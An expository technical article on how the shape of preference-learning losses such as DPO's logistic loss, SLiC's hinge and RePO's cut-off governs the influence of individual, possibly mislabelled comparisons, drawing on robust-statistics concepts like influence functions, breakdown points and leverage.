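# How much influence one comparison should have: the shape of preference losses in robust statistics

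## Preference losses as estimators and the influence of one comparison

Preference learning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons instead of finished examples. A comparison (or pair) consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator labelled better than the other. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. Developers rely on comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Some labels are wrong because annotators misread, get tired or click the wrong button. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in one widely used dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, is inconsistent.

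A training algorithm converts each comparison into a penalty, called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The shape of the loss function determines how strongly each comparison influences the parameters. This matters most when the model and the label rank the two responses differently, because the model has a lot to learn from the comparison if the label is right, but a strong influence does a lot of harm if it is wrong. Statisticians have studied the same problem for ordinary measurements since the 1960s, in the field of robust statistics, and most of the concepts needed here come from their work.

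### Comparisons, rewards and the margin

The usual model of how labels arise is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

With equal rewards, each response wins half the time. A difference of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance of winning, and a difference of 6 gives it 99.75%. Under the model, then, even careful annotators will sometimes prefer the lower-reward response. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards.

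A reward model is a neural network that outputs $r$. Developers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the labelled winner and $y_l$ the labelled loser. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, and penalise it for diverging from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen earlier version of itself. A coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty.

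Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the RLHF problem. Write $q(y)$ for the probability that a language model gives to a response $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. For any reward $r$, the best language model under the drift penalty has

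$$q(y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over all possible responses. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log q(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the troublesome last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels in the difference. What remains is a quantity that the language model supplies directly, the margin:

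$$m = \beta\,\big[\log q_\theta(y_w) - \log q_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of $\pi_\theta$, the language model being trained, and $q_\theta$ is the ratio $q$ for that model. DPO minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$. For a reward model, the margin is $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, and the loss is the same. In both cases, $m$ measures how strongly the model ranks the labelled winner above the labelled loser. A misfitted pair is a comparison with a negative margin.

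In DPO the margin is relative to the reference model. Training normally begins with the language model equal to the reference, so every margin starts at zero, and a pair becomes misfitted only if training on the rest of the data pushes its margin below zero. The margin is also multiplied by $\beta$, so a moderate margin can correspond to a very large change in the odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of −6 means training has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{60}$ against the labelled winner.

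### One family of losses

DPO has many rivals, and Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several of them differ mainly in the function applied to the margin. Call that function $f$. The training objective over $n$ comparisons is then

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(m_i(\theta)\big).$$

Tang and colleagues arrive at this form by treating preference learning as binary classification. The natural goal would be to count the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but such a count is a step function, flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient gives training no direction. A smoother $f$ stands in for it. Decades of work on classifiers had already produced a stock of candidates, and Tang and colleagues matched them to the existing methods:

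| Loss | $f(m)$ | Preference method in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | DPO |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | IPO (identity preference optimisation) |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | none |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-m)^2$ | none |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | none |

The table leaves out the supervised term in SLiC as originally published. The only general requirement is that $f$ slopes downwards at zero, $f'(0) < 0$, so that when the model favours neither response in a pair, training moves the pair in the direction of its label. Tang and colleagues also prove that the language model that globally minimises $L$ is the same one that RLHF would produce from a reward model that globally minimises the same loss, so an analysis of $f$ covers both direct training and reward modelling.

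All of these methods are M-estimators, which means they minimise a sum of losses, one for each data point. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) reviews the textbook cases of squared loss, whose minimiser estimates the mean, and absolute loss, whose minimiser estimates the median. Maximum likelihood is another special case, and DPO is a maximum likelihood estimator as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds.

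### The influence of one comparison

The direct way to measure how much one comparison matters to the trained model is to remove it and train again, but doing this for every comparison in a dataset takes far too much compute. The classical shortcut is the influence function, which, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, estimates how the parameters respond when one training point's weight increases very slightly. For the family above, the derivation takes four steps.

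Start at the optimum $\hat\theta$, where the gradient of $L$ is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of one comparison's loss is $f'(m_i)\,\nabla m_i$. Write $w(m) = -f'(m)$ for minus the slope of the loss. The condition for an optimum then says that the pulls of all the comparisons cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(m_i)\, \nabla m_i = 0.$$

Next, put a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ on one comparison $z$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \varepsilon f(m_z(\theta))$. The optimum shifts to some $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$, which satisfies

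$$\nabla L\big(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)\big) - \varepsilon\, w(m_z)\, \nabla m_z = 0.$$

Then differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. With $H$ for the Hessian of $L$ at $\hat\theta$ (the matrix of its second derivatives), the result is

$$H\, \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} - w(m_z)\, \nabla m_z = 0.$$

Finally, solve for the shift:

$$\text{IF}(z) = \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = H^{-1}\, w(m_z)\, \nabla m_z.$$

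Fujisawa and colleagues follow the same steps for DPO, but they mix in a share $\varepsilon$ of flipped comparisons instead of reweighting a single one. The formula has the same structure as the one Loh (2015) gives for linear regression in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*. Loh's formula multiplies the slope of the loss at the residual by the inverse of the average curvature and by the data point's vector of covariates.

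The influence of a comparison is thus a product of three factors. The influence curve $w(m)$ is a single number that depends only on the margin, and the developer sets it by choosing $f$. Leverage is the size and direction of $\nabla m$. In DPO it equals $\beta\,[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]$, so it depends on the texts and the network, and two comparisons with equal margins can have very different leverage. Curvature, which enters through $H^{-1}$, describes how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters, so a comparison moves the model very little in a direction that thousands of others constrain.

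DPO's logistic loss gives $w(m) = \sigma(-m)$, a weight that increases as the model ranks the pair more wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because a naive version without it made the language model degenerate.

To see how the factors combine, suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, and 90 prefer A. The only parameter is $\theta$, the reward of A minus the reward of B. Minimizing the logistic loss gives $\theta = \log(90/10) = 2.20$, where the curvature is 0.09 and the leverage of any vote is ±1. Another vote for A has $w = 0.1$ and an influence of 0.1/0.09 = 1.1, while another vote for B has $w = 0.9$ and an influence of −10. Dividing these influences by the 100 existing votes gives predicted shifts of +0.011 and −0.10. Refitting gives exact shifts of +0.011 and −0.095, so another vote for B moves the estimate about nine times as far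 as another vote for A.

The toy case also shows where the formula stops working. If we add 30 votes for B, the first-order prediction is a shift of −3, which would put B ahead. The exact estimate is $\log(90/40) = 0.81$, so A is still ahead. The influence function is a slope at $\varepsilon = 0$, and flip rates of 20% or more are not close to zero. It is better for ranking comparisons by their local effect than for predicting how heavy contamination will change the estimate.

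The derivation makes two further assumptions that may not hold for language models. The first is that training has reached an optimum, whereas developers usually stop earlier. If the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters ranks every pair correctly, the logistic loss may have no finite optimum, because larger margins always lower it. The second is that $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Otherwise the inverse either does not exist or does not describe a minimum. A network with billions of parameters, trained on some tens of thousands of comparisons, has many directions in which hardly any margin changes, and the curvature along those directions is close to zero. Researchers who compute influences for real models therefore simplify. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025)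 reduces the calculation to a dot product between the gradient of a training pair and the average gradient on a validation set, which leaves out the curvature. What the result measures then depends on the validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) points out that with a set favouring concise answers, influence can be used to detect training comparisons that reward length.

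The loss function enters the formula twice, because $H$ contains it too:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ f''(m_i)\, \nabla m_i \nabla m_i^{\top} - w(m_i)\, \nabla^2 m_i \Big].$$

Therefore, only the relative heights of the influence curve $w$ at different margins matter. Multiplying $f$ by ten also multiplies $w$ and $H$ by ten, which leaves the influence of every comparison unchanged.

### The vocabulary of robust statistics

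Suppose a laboratory weighs an object five times and gets 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 grams, but somebody types the last value as 102. The mean jumps from 10.0 to 28.4, while the median stays at 10.0. Peter Huber's founding 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992), developed a theory of estimators between the mean and the median. It models bad data as $\varepsilon$-contamination, in which a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the observations comes from the distribution the analyst has in mind and a share $\varepsilon$ comes from some other distribution. If that other distribution can be anything, even a tiny $\varepsilon$ can shift the mean by any amount.

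Lecture slides by Loh, following a standard textbook by Frank Hampel and colleagues, list what a robust method should achieve. It should be efficient, meaning nearly as precise on clean data as the best available method. Small departures from the clean distribution should change the result only slightly, and larger ones should not be catastrophic. The slides also explain that deleting the outliers first and then proceeding as usual is harder than it sounds, because recognising an outlier already requires a fairly robust estimate and several outliers together can mask each other.

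The influence function, from Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), describes how an estimator responds to small departures. The paper treats it as the estimator's first derivative. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest size of the influence function over all possible data points. It is infinite for the mean and finite for the median.

For large departures, robustness is measured by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to send the estimate to infinity. One bad value in $n$ is enough for the mean, while the median holds until half the data are bad. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call this measure very pessimistic because it reflects only the worst case. They propose counting how many observations must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. That version suits comparisons well.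 In the toy case of 90 votes against 10, erasing A's lead would require flipping 40 votes.

Two loss functions serve as the standard pictures of robustness. Both apply to a residual $u$, the gap between a measurement and its fitted value, and both have a tuning constant $\xi$. Huber's loss is quadratic up to $\xi$ and linear beyond it. Its slope, which is the influence curve for measurements, equals $u$ for small residuals and stays at $\xi$ however large the residual becomes. Such a curve is bounded. Tukey's biweight has the slope

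$$u\left(1 - \frac{u^2}{\xi^2}\right)^2 \ \text{ for } |u| \le \xi, \qquad 0 \ \text{ for } |u| > \xi.$$

The curve rises at first, peaks at about $0.45\,\xi$, and falls back to zero at $\xi$, so observations beyond $\xi$ don't affect the estimate. Such a curve is called redescending. Loh uses the word only for curves that reach zero at a finite point, while others, including *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) and Fujisawa and colleagues, also use it for curves that only approach zero. The wider definition is the useful one for preference losses.

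On the five weighings, with $\xi = 1$, Huber's loss gives 10.2 and Tukey's gives 9.95. The typing error still has its maximum influence of 1 on Huber's estimate, and has no effect on Tukey's. But Tukey's loss has a second local minimum at 102, where the single wrong value fits perfectly and the four good ones count as outliers, and a search that starts there will stay there. Redescending curves have this problem in general. The usual remedy, which Loh analyses, is to find a decent starting point with a convex loss such as Huber's and then switch to the redescending one.

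A convex preference loss can have a bounded curve, but not a redescending one. If $f$ is convex, its slope cannot decrease as $m$ increases, so $w(m)$ cannot decrease as the margin falls. With $f'(0) < 0$, every misfitted pair therefore pulls at least as hard as a pair at margin zero. Of the six losses in the table above, only the Savage loss is not convex (although Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses), and only its curve returns to zero for badly misfitted pairs. Giving up convexity also makes it harder to guarantee that $H$ is positive definite, because $f''$ is negative at some margins.

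Redescending losses also seem to have better breakdown points. For estimating a single central value, a redescending loss can attain a breakdown point of one half, according to *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*. In linear regression, if both covariates and measurements can be corrupted, convex losses do as badly as the mean, and one bad point in $n$ is enough to break the estimate. If only the measurements can be corrupted, the breakdown point depends on how fast the loss grows in its tail, according to *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses* (2026). Label flips resemble this last case, since they leave the prompt and the two responses unchanged.

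### What changes when the data are comparisons

A typing error can turn 10 grams into 102 or into a million. A comparison has no room for an error like that. Its label takes two values, so the worst that an annotator can do to a given pair is to record it the wrong way round, a label flip. Fujisawa and colleagues accordingly adapt the contamination model: a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons is clean and a share $\varepsilon$, below one half, is flipped. (If more than half could be flipped, nothing in the labels would distinguish mostly wrong data from mostly correct data about people with the opposite tastes.)

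With the parameters fixed, flipping a comparison changes its margin from $m$ to $-m$ and reverses the direction of the gradient. The clean comparison would have contributed $w(m)\,\nabla m$ to the balance of pulls, and the flipped one contributes $-w(-m)\,\nabla m$. The damage is the difference, $w(m) + w(-m)$ times the leverage. A redescending curve can remove the $w(-m)$ term, which is the pull in the wrong direction, but not the $w(m)$ term, which is the lost pull of the clean comparison.

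An outlier among comparisons is therefore a label to which the model assigns a low probability, rather than an extreme measurement, and how extreme it is depends on the model. Flipping a pair with a margin of 0.1 produces a margin of −0.1, which is too small to stand out. At the start of DPO training, all margins are zero, so the dataset contains no outliers, whatever the flip rate. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) show in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that when the true margins are known and a pair is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $|d|$ is the absolute value of the true margin. That is 12% at a margin of 2 and 0.25% at 6. They also show that finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons requires margins of order $\log n$, which is about 11 for 60,000 comparisons. Changing the loss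 function cannot remove this limit, because the labels do not contain the necessary information.

For a fixed pair, a comparison's influence is bounded because the label cannot be extreme, but this does not guarantee robustness. *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024), which studies logistic regression with several categories, observes that an error in the response only changes the category, so influence stays bounded with respect to the response. The same study calls it well known that maximum likelihood is still not robust to such errors. Even with bounded influence, comparisons can do a lot of damage together when many are near the bound and push the estimate in the same direction.

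Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The breakdown behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the logistic regression*, proved that adding severe outliers drives the logistic estimate to zero, never to infinity. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) calls this "implosion" and shows it happening with as few as five or ten added outliers. For preference data, an imploded estimate means the model no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Random flips also shrink the estimate in the toy case. If 20% of the votes are flipped at random, the expected split goes from 90–10 to 74–26 and the estimated reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05, though the ranking stays the same.

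Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, names two ways binary data can go bad, wrong labels and extreme points in the design. In comparison data, the extreme points are unusual prompts or responses with high leverage. The ceiling on $w$ does not show how differently the two kinds of curve handle these points. If the reward is linear in some features of the response, doubling the difference in features between the two responses doubles both the margin and the leverage. Under a bounded curve that levels off above zero, the influence of a misfitted pair therefore grows without limit as the pair becomes more unusual. If the curve instead falls to zero fast enough, the product of $w$ and the leverage also falls to zero. This is why *Just Identified Indirect Inference Estimator* (2022) can use Tukey's weights in logistic regression without a separate correction for extreme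 covariates, which Huber's weights do require. In a neural network the margin and its gradient are less tightly linked, so the argument is suggestive at best.

From here on, we compare the influence curves of all losses at margins of −6, −2, 0 and 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these margins correspond to the following probabilities.

| Margin $m$ | Probability that the model assigns to the recorded label | Situation |
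|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | The model ranks the pair the other way, with near certainty |
| −2 | 12% | The model ranks the pair the other way, with some confidence |
| 0 | 50% | The model has no preference |
| 2 | 88% | The model ranks the pair as the label does |

A margin of −2 does not by itself indicate an error. Even if the model is exactly right and every annotator reports honestly, about one label in eight on pairs with a true reward difference of 2 will have that margin. For a difference of 6, one label in 400 will have a margin of −6. Because the overall scale of a loss cancels out of the influence function, the curves should be compared by their heights at −6 or −2 relative to their heights at 0.

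## Logistic and hinge losses: influence with a ceiling

DPO's logistic loss and SLiC's hinge loss both limit how hard a single label can pull, and under both the pull stays at or near that limit however badly the model misfits the pair. Their influence curves are

$$w_{\text{logistic}}(m) = \sigma(-m), \qquad w_{\text{hinge}}(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & m < 1 \\ 0 & m > 1. \end{cases}$$

| Margin $m$ | Logistic $w$ | Logistic $w$ relative to its height at 0 | Hinge $w$ |
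|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 2.00 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.24 | 0 |

The two curves nearly coincide for misfitted pairs, although a badly misfitted pair has twice the influence of an undecided one under the logistic loss and the same influence under the hinge. The curves differ mainly for pairs that the model already ranks as the label does. At a margin of 2, a pair has about an eighth of the maximum influence under the logistic loss and none under the hinge.

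### Why the logistic loss weights surprising labels so heavily

Suppose that a model correctly estimates the reward difference $d$ between two responses, and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. A share $\sigma(d)$ of the labels favours the higher-reward response, and each of these pulls with weight $\sigma(-d)$ towards a wider gap. The remaining share $\sigma(-d)$ favours the other response, and each of those labels pulls with weight $\sigma(d)$ towards a narrower gap. The two totals are equal, so the estimate doesn't change. With $d = 6$, there are about 403 expected labels for every surprising one, and it takes the full weight of the surprising label to offset them.

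The best argument for the logistic curve is that, if the labels are honest, giving the surprising ones less weight and changing nothing else would make the model overstate every difference in reward. The logistic loss is also the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, so when Bradley-Terry holds, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

The logistic loss also has the advantage of being convex, so if the reward is linear in the parameters, it has no false minima of the kind that Tukey's loss had in the weighing example. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their margins are not linear in their parameters. But a pair keeps its influence however badly the model fits it, so misfitted pairs can still correct a model that went wrong early in training.

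Wills, Li and Ying (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure departures from Bradley-Terry with a quantity called the triangle-curl. For three responses, it is the sum of the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. Under Bradley-Terry each term is a difference of rewards, so the sum is zero. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 88% of the time, the sum is about 6, and the best reward model gives all three responses the same reward. Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting excess logistic loss that grows with the curl and, under extra boundedness assumptions, a lower bound proportional to the curl. This is a weak objection to the logistic loss in particular, since a single reward per response cannot represent a cycle under any choice of $f$.

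### SLiC and the hinge

The hinge entered preference learning through Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, who minimise

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

The first term compares raw log-probabilities, without subtracting the reference model's. The second is ordinary supervised training on a target response $y_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of it in memory. Zhao and colleagues tested the method by summarizing Reddit posts. Human raters preferred summaries from their 770-million-parameter model to those from a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time. The SLiC summaries were a little longer, though, and at equal lengths the two models did about equally well.

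When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human comparisons, whose summaries had come from other models, the loss fell as expected, but their model's summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. Training converged when they used pairs sampled from their own model and labeled by a ranking model. They suspect that the unfamiliar summaries caused the problem. Whatever the cause, the limit on each pair's influence did not prevent the pairs from jointly making the model's summaries longer and longer.

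The hinge in the table above, which applies to DPO's margin, comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, 2023). They describe DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, the classifier for which the hinge loss is best known. They dropped the supervised term because it did not significantly improve their results. Their default scale factor was 0.05, so the hinge loss reached zero only after training had shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{20}$.

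The two losses are more closely related than the table suggests. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that DPO's loss is a smoothed hinge whose corner lies where the model's log-odds equal the reference model's, and that a larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper. If the reference model strongly favours the labelled loser, the trained model can pass this corner and still give the loser the higher probability.

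The earlier example of 90 votes for A and 10 for B shows how differently the two losses summarise the same labels. The logistic estimate of A's lead was 2.20, and it fell to 1.05 when random flips turned the expected split into 74–26. The hinge estimate is exactly 1 in both cases. It would also be 1 at 51–49, and it jumps to −1 as soon as B is ahead. For repeated votes on one pair, then, the hinge behaves like a median: flips have no effect until they change the majority, but the estimate cannot distinguish a landslide from a narrow win. (The influence function in its simple form does not apply here, because the hinge has no curvature except at its corner.)

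Most preference datasets, though, have a single label per pair rather than a hundred votes. A flipped label then does damage by changing how the model ranks similar pairs.

### Why a ceiling does not make a loss robust

Take 60,000 comparisons with clear-cut true preferences and equal leverage, and flip 20% of them at random. Suppose the model ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 2. Under the logistic loss, the 48,000 clean pairs push the margin up with weight 0.119 each, about 5,700 in total. The 12,000 flipped pairs push it down with weight 0.881 each, about 10,600 in total. The margin therefore shrinks until the two totals are equal, at $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

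The ceiling does little here because clean pairs lose influence as the model learns them, while flipped pairs approach full weight. At a margin of $m$, one flipped pair cancels $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$ clean ones, which is about 7 at a margin of 2 and 403 at a margin of 6. This same balance makes the logistic loss accurate when the labels reflect real preferences. The loss treats a flipped label the same as a real but unexpected preference, so the fitted probabilities account for both.

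In this example the ranking survives, because the flips are random and the pairs are alike. When they are not alike, leverage matters, and statisticians worked out the consequences for logistic regression long before there were language models to train. They call the balance of pulls the score equation, which Victoria-Feser writes as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \mu_i)\, x_i = 0,$$

where $y_i$ is the label (0 or 1), $\mu_i$ is the predicted probability of a 1, and $x_i$ is the vector of covariates. For a comparison, $x_i$ is the difference in features between the winner and the loser, and $y_i - \mu_i$ is $\sigma(-m)$. The first factor can never exceed 1 in size, but nothing limits the second. The score is thus bounded in the label and unbounded in the covariates.

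*A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of leverage points, which are observations with extreme covariates. The model classifies good leverage points correctly, and they hardly affect the fit. It generally misclassifies bad ones, which strongly influence the maximum likelihood estimate.

One bad leverage point can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose the reward is $\theta$ times a single feature. In 100 correctly labelled pairs, the winner's feature is 1 higher than the loser's, and in one flipped pair, the labelled winner's is 200 lower. Near $\theta = 0$ the hinge gives every pair weight 1, so the clean pairs pull $\theta$ up with a total of 100 and the flipped pair pulls it down with 200. The estimate is −0.005, which ranks all 100 clean pairs incorrectly. The logistic loss gives almost the same estimate.

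Croux and colleagues proved that, for a logistic regression with $k$ covariates, adding $2k$ well-placed points is enough to drive all the slopes towards zero, however large the original dataset. Their proof puts two points with opposite labels far out along each covariate's axis. Any sizeable slope then makes at least one observation extremely improbable, so the likelihood is higher with slopes near zero. In a classic medical dataset of 39 observations, a single added outlier was enough to drive both slopes towards zero, and accuracy on the data fell to nearly 50%. The standard errors don't reveal the problem, because they don't become very large when the estimate shrinks.

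Wrong labels can also cause bias without extreme covariates. Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* had already called the maximum likelihood fit "extremely sensitive" to outlying responses as well as to extreme design points. In Victoria-Feser's simulations, with 100 observations and two ordinary covariates, flipping 1% of the labels could bias the estimate, while robust alternatives withstood at least 3%. The damage depended heavily on the true parameters, and with another set, flipping 5% of the labels did almost no harm.

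It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Networks normalise their internal features, which should rule out a pair 200 times as extreme as the rest. But in DPO, a pair's leverage depends on gradients summed over every token, so it can vary a lot between short and long responses.

Fujisawa and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO. As a flipped pair becomes more misfitted, its weight in the influence function approaches a non-zero constant, so they classify DPO as bounded but not redescending. They reserve the word "robust" for losses whose influence goes to zero. This is a demanding definition, because a finite ceiling already counts as a form of robustness in Hampel's framework. The requirement also applies only in the limit, as a pair's misfit grows without bound.

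### How the tail of the loss holds the model near its reference

The choice between logistic and hinge loss matters for well-fitted pairs even if every label is correct. With one label per pair, a sufficiently flexible model can rank the whole dataset correctly, and the logistic loss then has no finite optimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that in this case the DPO minimiser does not depend on the reference model for any $\beta$. The hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 1, where the two log-ratios to the reference model differ by $1/\beta$, so both $\beta$ and the reference model still affect where training ends.

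In practice the logistic margin grows slowly. Under plain gradient descent with constant leverage, getting from 0 to 12 takes about 400 times as long as getting from 0 to 6. Developers stop training well before the margin approaches infinity, and DPO models do stay near their reference models. Hu and colleagues argue that early stopping is a constraint, whereas the equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes unconstrained minimisation. When they added the same weight penalty to both objectives in a small simulation, the two solutions moved further apart as the penalty grew. So a defender of the logistic loss cannot rely on early stopping and also claim exact equivalence.

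Tang and colleagues give the most general account of how the shape of a loss regularises. Write $\rho$ for the difference of the two log-ratios, so that $m = \beta\rho$, and expand the loss around $\rho = 0$, where training starts:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the second term rewards moving towards the labelled winners. The third term penalises moving away from the reference model in either direction. The relative strength of these two terms depends on $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss used by IPO.

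The expansion holds only near the reference model. For the logistic loss, it predicts that margins will settle at 2, but on separable data they never settle. For the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero, it predicts no regularisation. Further from the reference, the behaviour of the margins depends on the slope of the loss at large positive margins. If the slope stays negative, as with the logistic loss, margins keep growing at a diminishing rate. If it reaches zero, as with the hinge loss, they stop growing, and if it turns positive, as with the squared loss, they shrink back. Tang and colleagues conclude that at a given $\beta$ the hinge and squared losses keep the model closer to its reference, and that the logistic loss needs a larger $\beta$ to match them.

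Their example has three responses, a uniform reference model, and labels that always rank the first response above the second and the second above the third. The logistic loss pushes the probability of the first response towards 1 for every $\beta$. The hinge loss stops pushing once neighbouring responses differ by $1/\beta$ in log-probability. The first response then has a probability of 67% with $\beta = 1$, but 99.995% with $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice in DPO, so the hinge loss prevents a near-deterministic model only if $\beta$ is large enough.

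Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference mostly disappears once developers tune $\beta$. They trained summarisation models with all six losses over a wide range of $\beta$, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. At large fixed values of $\beta$, the squared loss kept models closest to the reference, with the hinge in the middle and the logistic loss further out, as expected from the theory. But the losses reached similar peak win rates at similar distances from the reference model, although the best $\beta$ was around 1 for the squared losses and mostly around 10 for the others. On this evidence, the tail at positive margins largely determines what a given value of $\beta$ means. The experiments did not vary the flip rate, so they do not show whether the tail at negative margins matters.

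### ReLU-based preference optimisation and the case for a cut-off

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) revives the hinge loss by modifying SimPO, a 2024 method that drops the reference model and defines the margin $M$ as the winner's average log-probability per token minus the loser's. SimPO applies a logistic loss with weight $\sigma(\beta(\gamma - M))$, where $\gamma$ is a target margin. RePO replaces this loss with $\max(0, \gamma - M)$, so a pair has weight 1 below the target and 0 above it. SimPO's weight approaches this step as $\beta$ grows. RePO removes $\beta$, leaving only $\gamma$ to tune.

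RePO's main claimed advantage is that it ignores pairs the model has already learned. In one run with $\gamma = 0.4$, the share of pairs with zero gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of 467. Performance first improved and then fell as $\gamma$ increased. Wu and colleagues interpret the fall as over-optimisation once too few pairs have zero gradient.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that reports win rates adjusted for response length, RePO beat SimPO in all four model settings, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The hinge shape alone can't explain good results, because SLiC has the same influence curve and lost to DPO in three of the same four settings, by 5 to 14 points. The definition of the margin and SLiC's supervised term evidently matter more than the curve.

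Wu and colleagues ran a more informative test that changed only the curve. Putting the step into DPO raised its win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on a Llama model and from 70.4% to 73.8% on a Gemma model. A hybrid, RePO++, which keeps the logistic weights below the target and sets them to zero above it, reached 50.8% and 71.8%. Both versions improved every score in the table, for both DPO and SimPO, and neither was consistently better. This is decent evidence for giving well-fitted pairs no weight. We can conclude little from it about misfitted pairs, because flat and graded weights did about equally well, and labels produced by a reward model may contain different errors from those of human annotators.

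Wu and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They prove that a hinge with its corner at zero is the convex envelope of the ranking error (the highest convex function that never exceeds it on a given interval), and they infer that minimising the hinge also minimises the error. That holds for a single margin but not for a sum over conflicting labels, as the example with one flipped pair and 100 clean ones showed. The method also needs a positive $\gamma$, because with the corner at zero, a model that scores all responses equally already has zero loss.

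Other recent methods use a cut-off for similar reasons. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) applies a hinge to each response's reward separately, on the grounds that smooth losses waste a half-billion-parameter model's updates on examples it already classifies well. *SLIME* (2026) multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid, so the loss is exactly zero beyond a target and close to an ordinary hinge for badly misfitted pairs. Neither method reduces the influence of a flipped label that the model confidently rejects.

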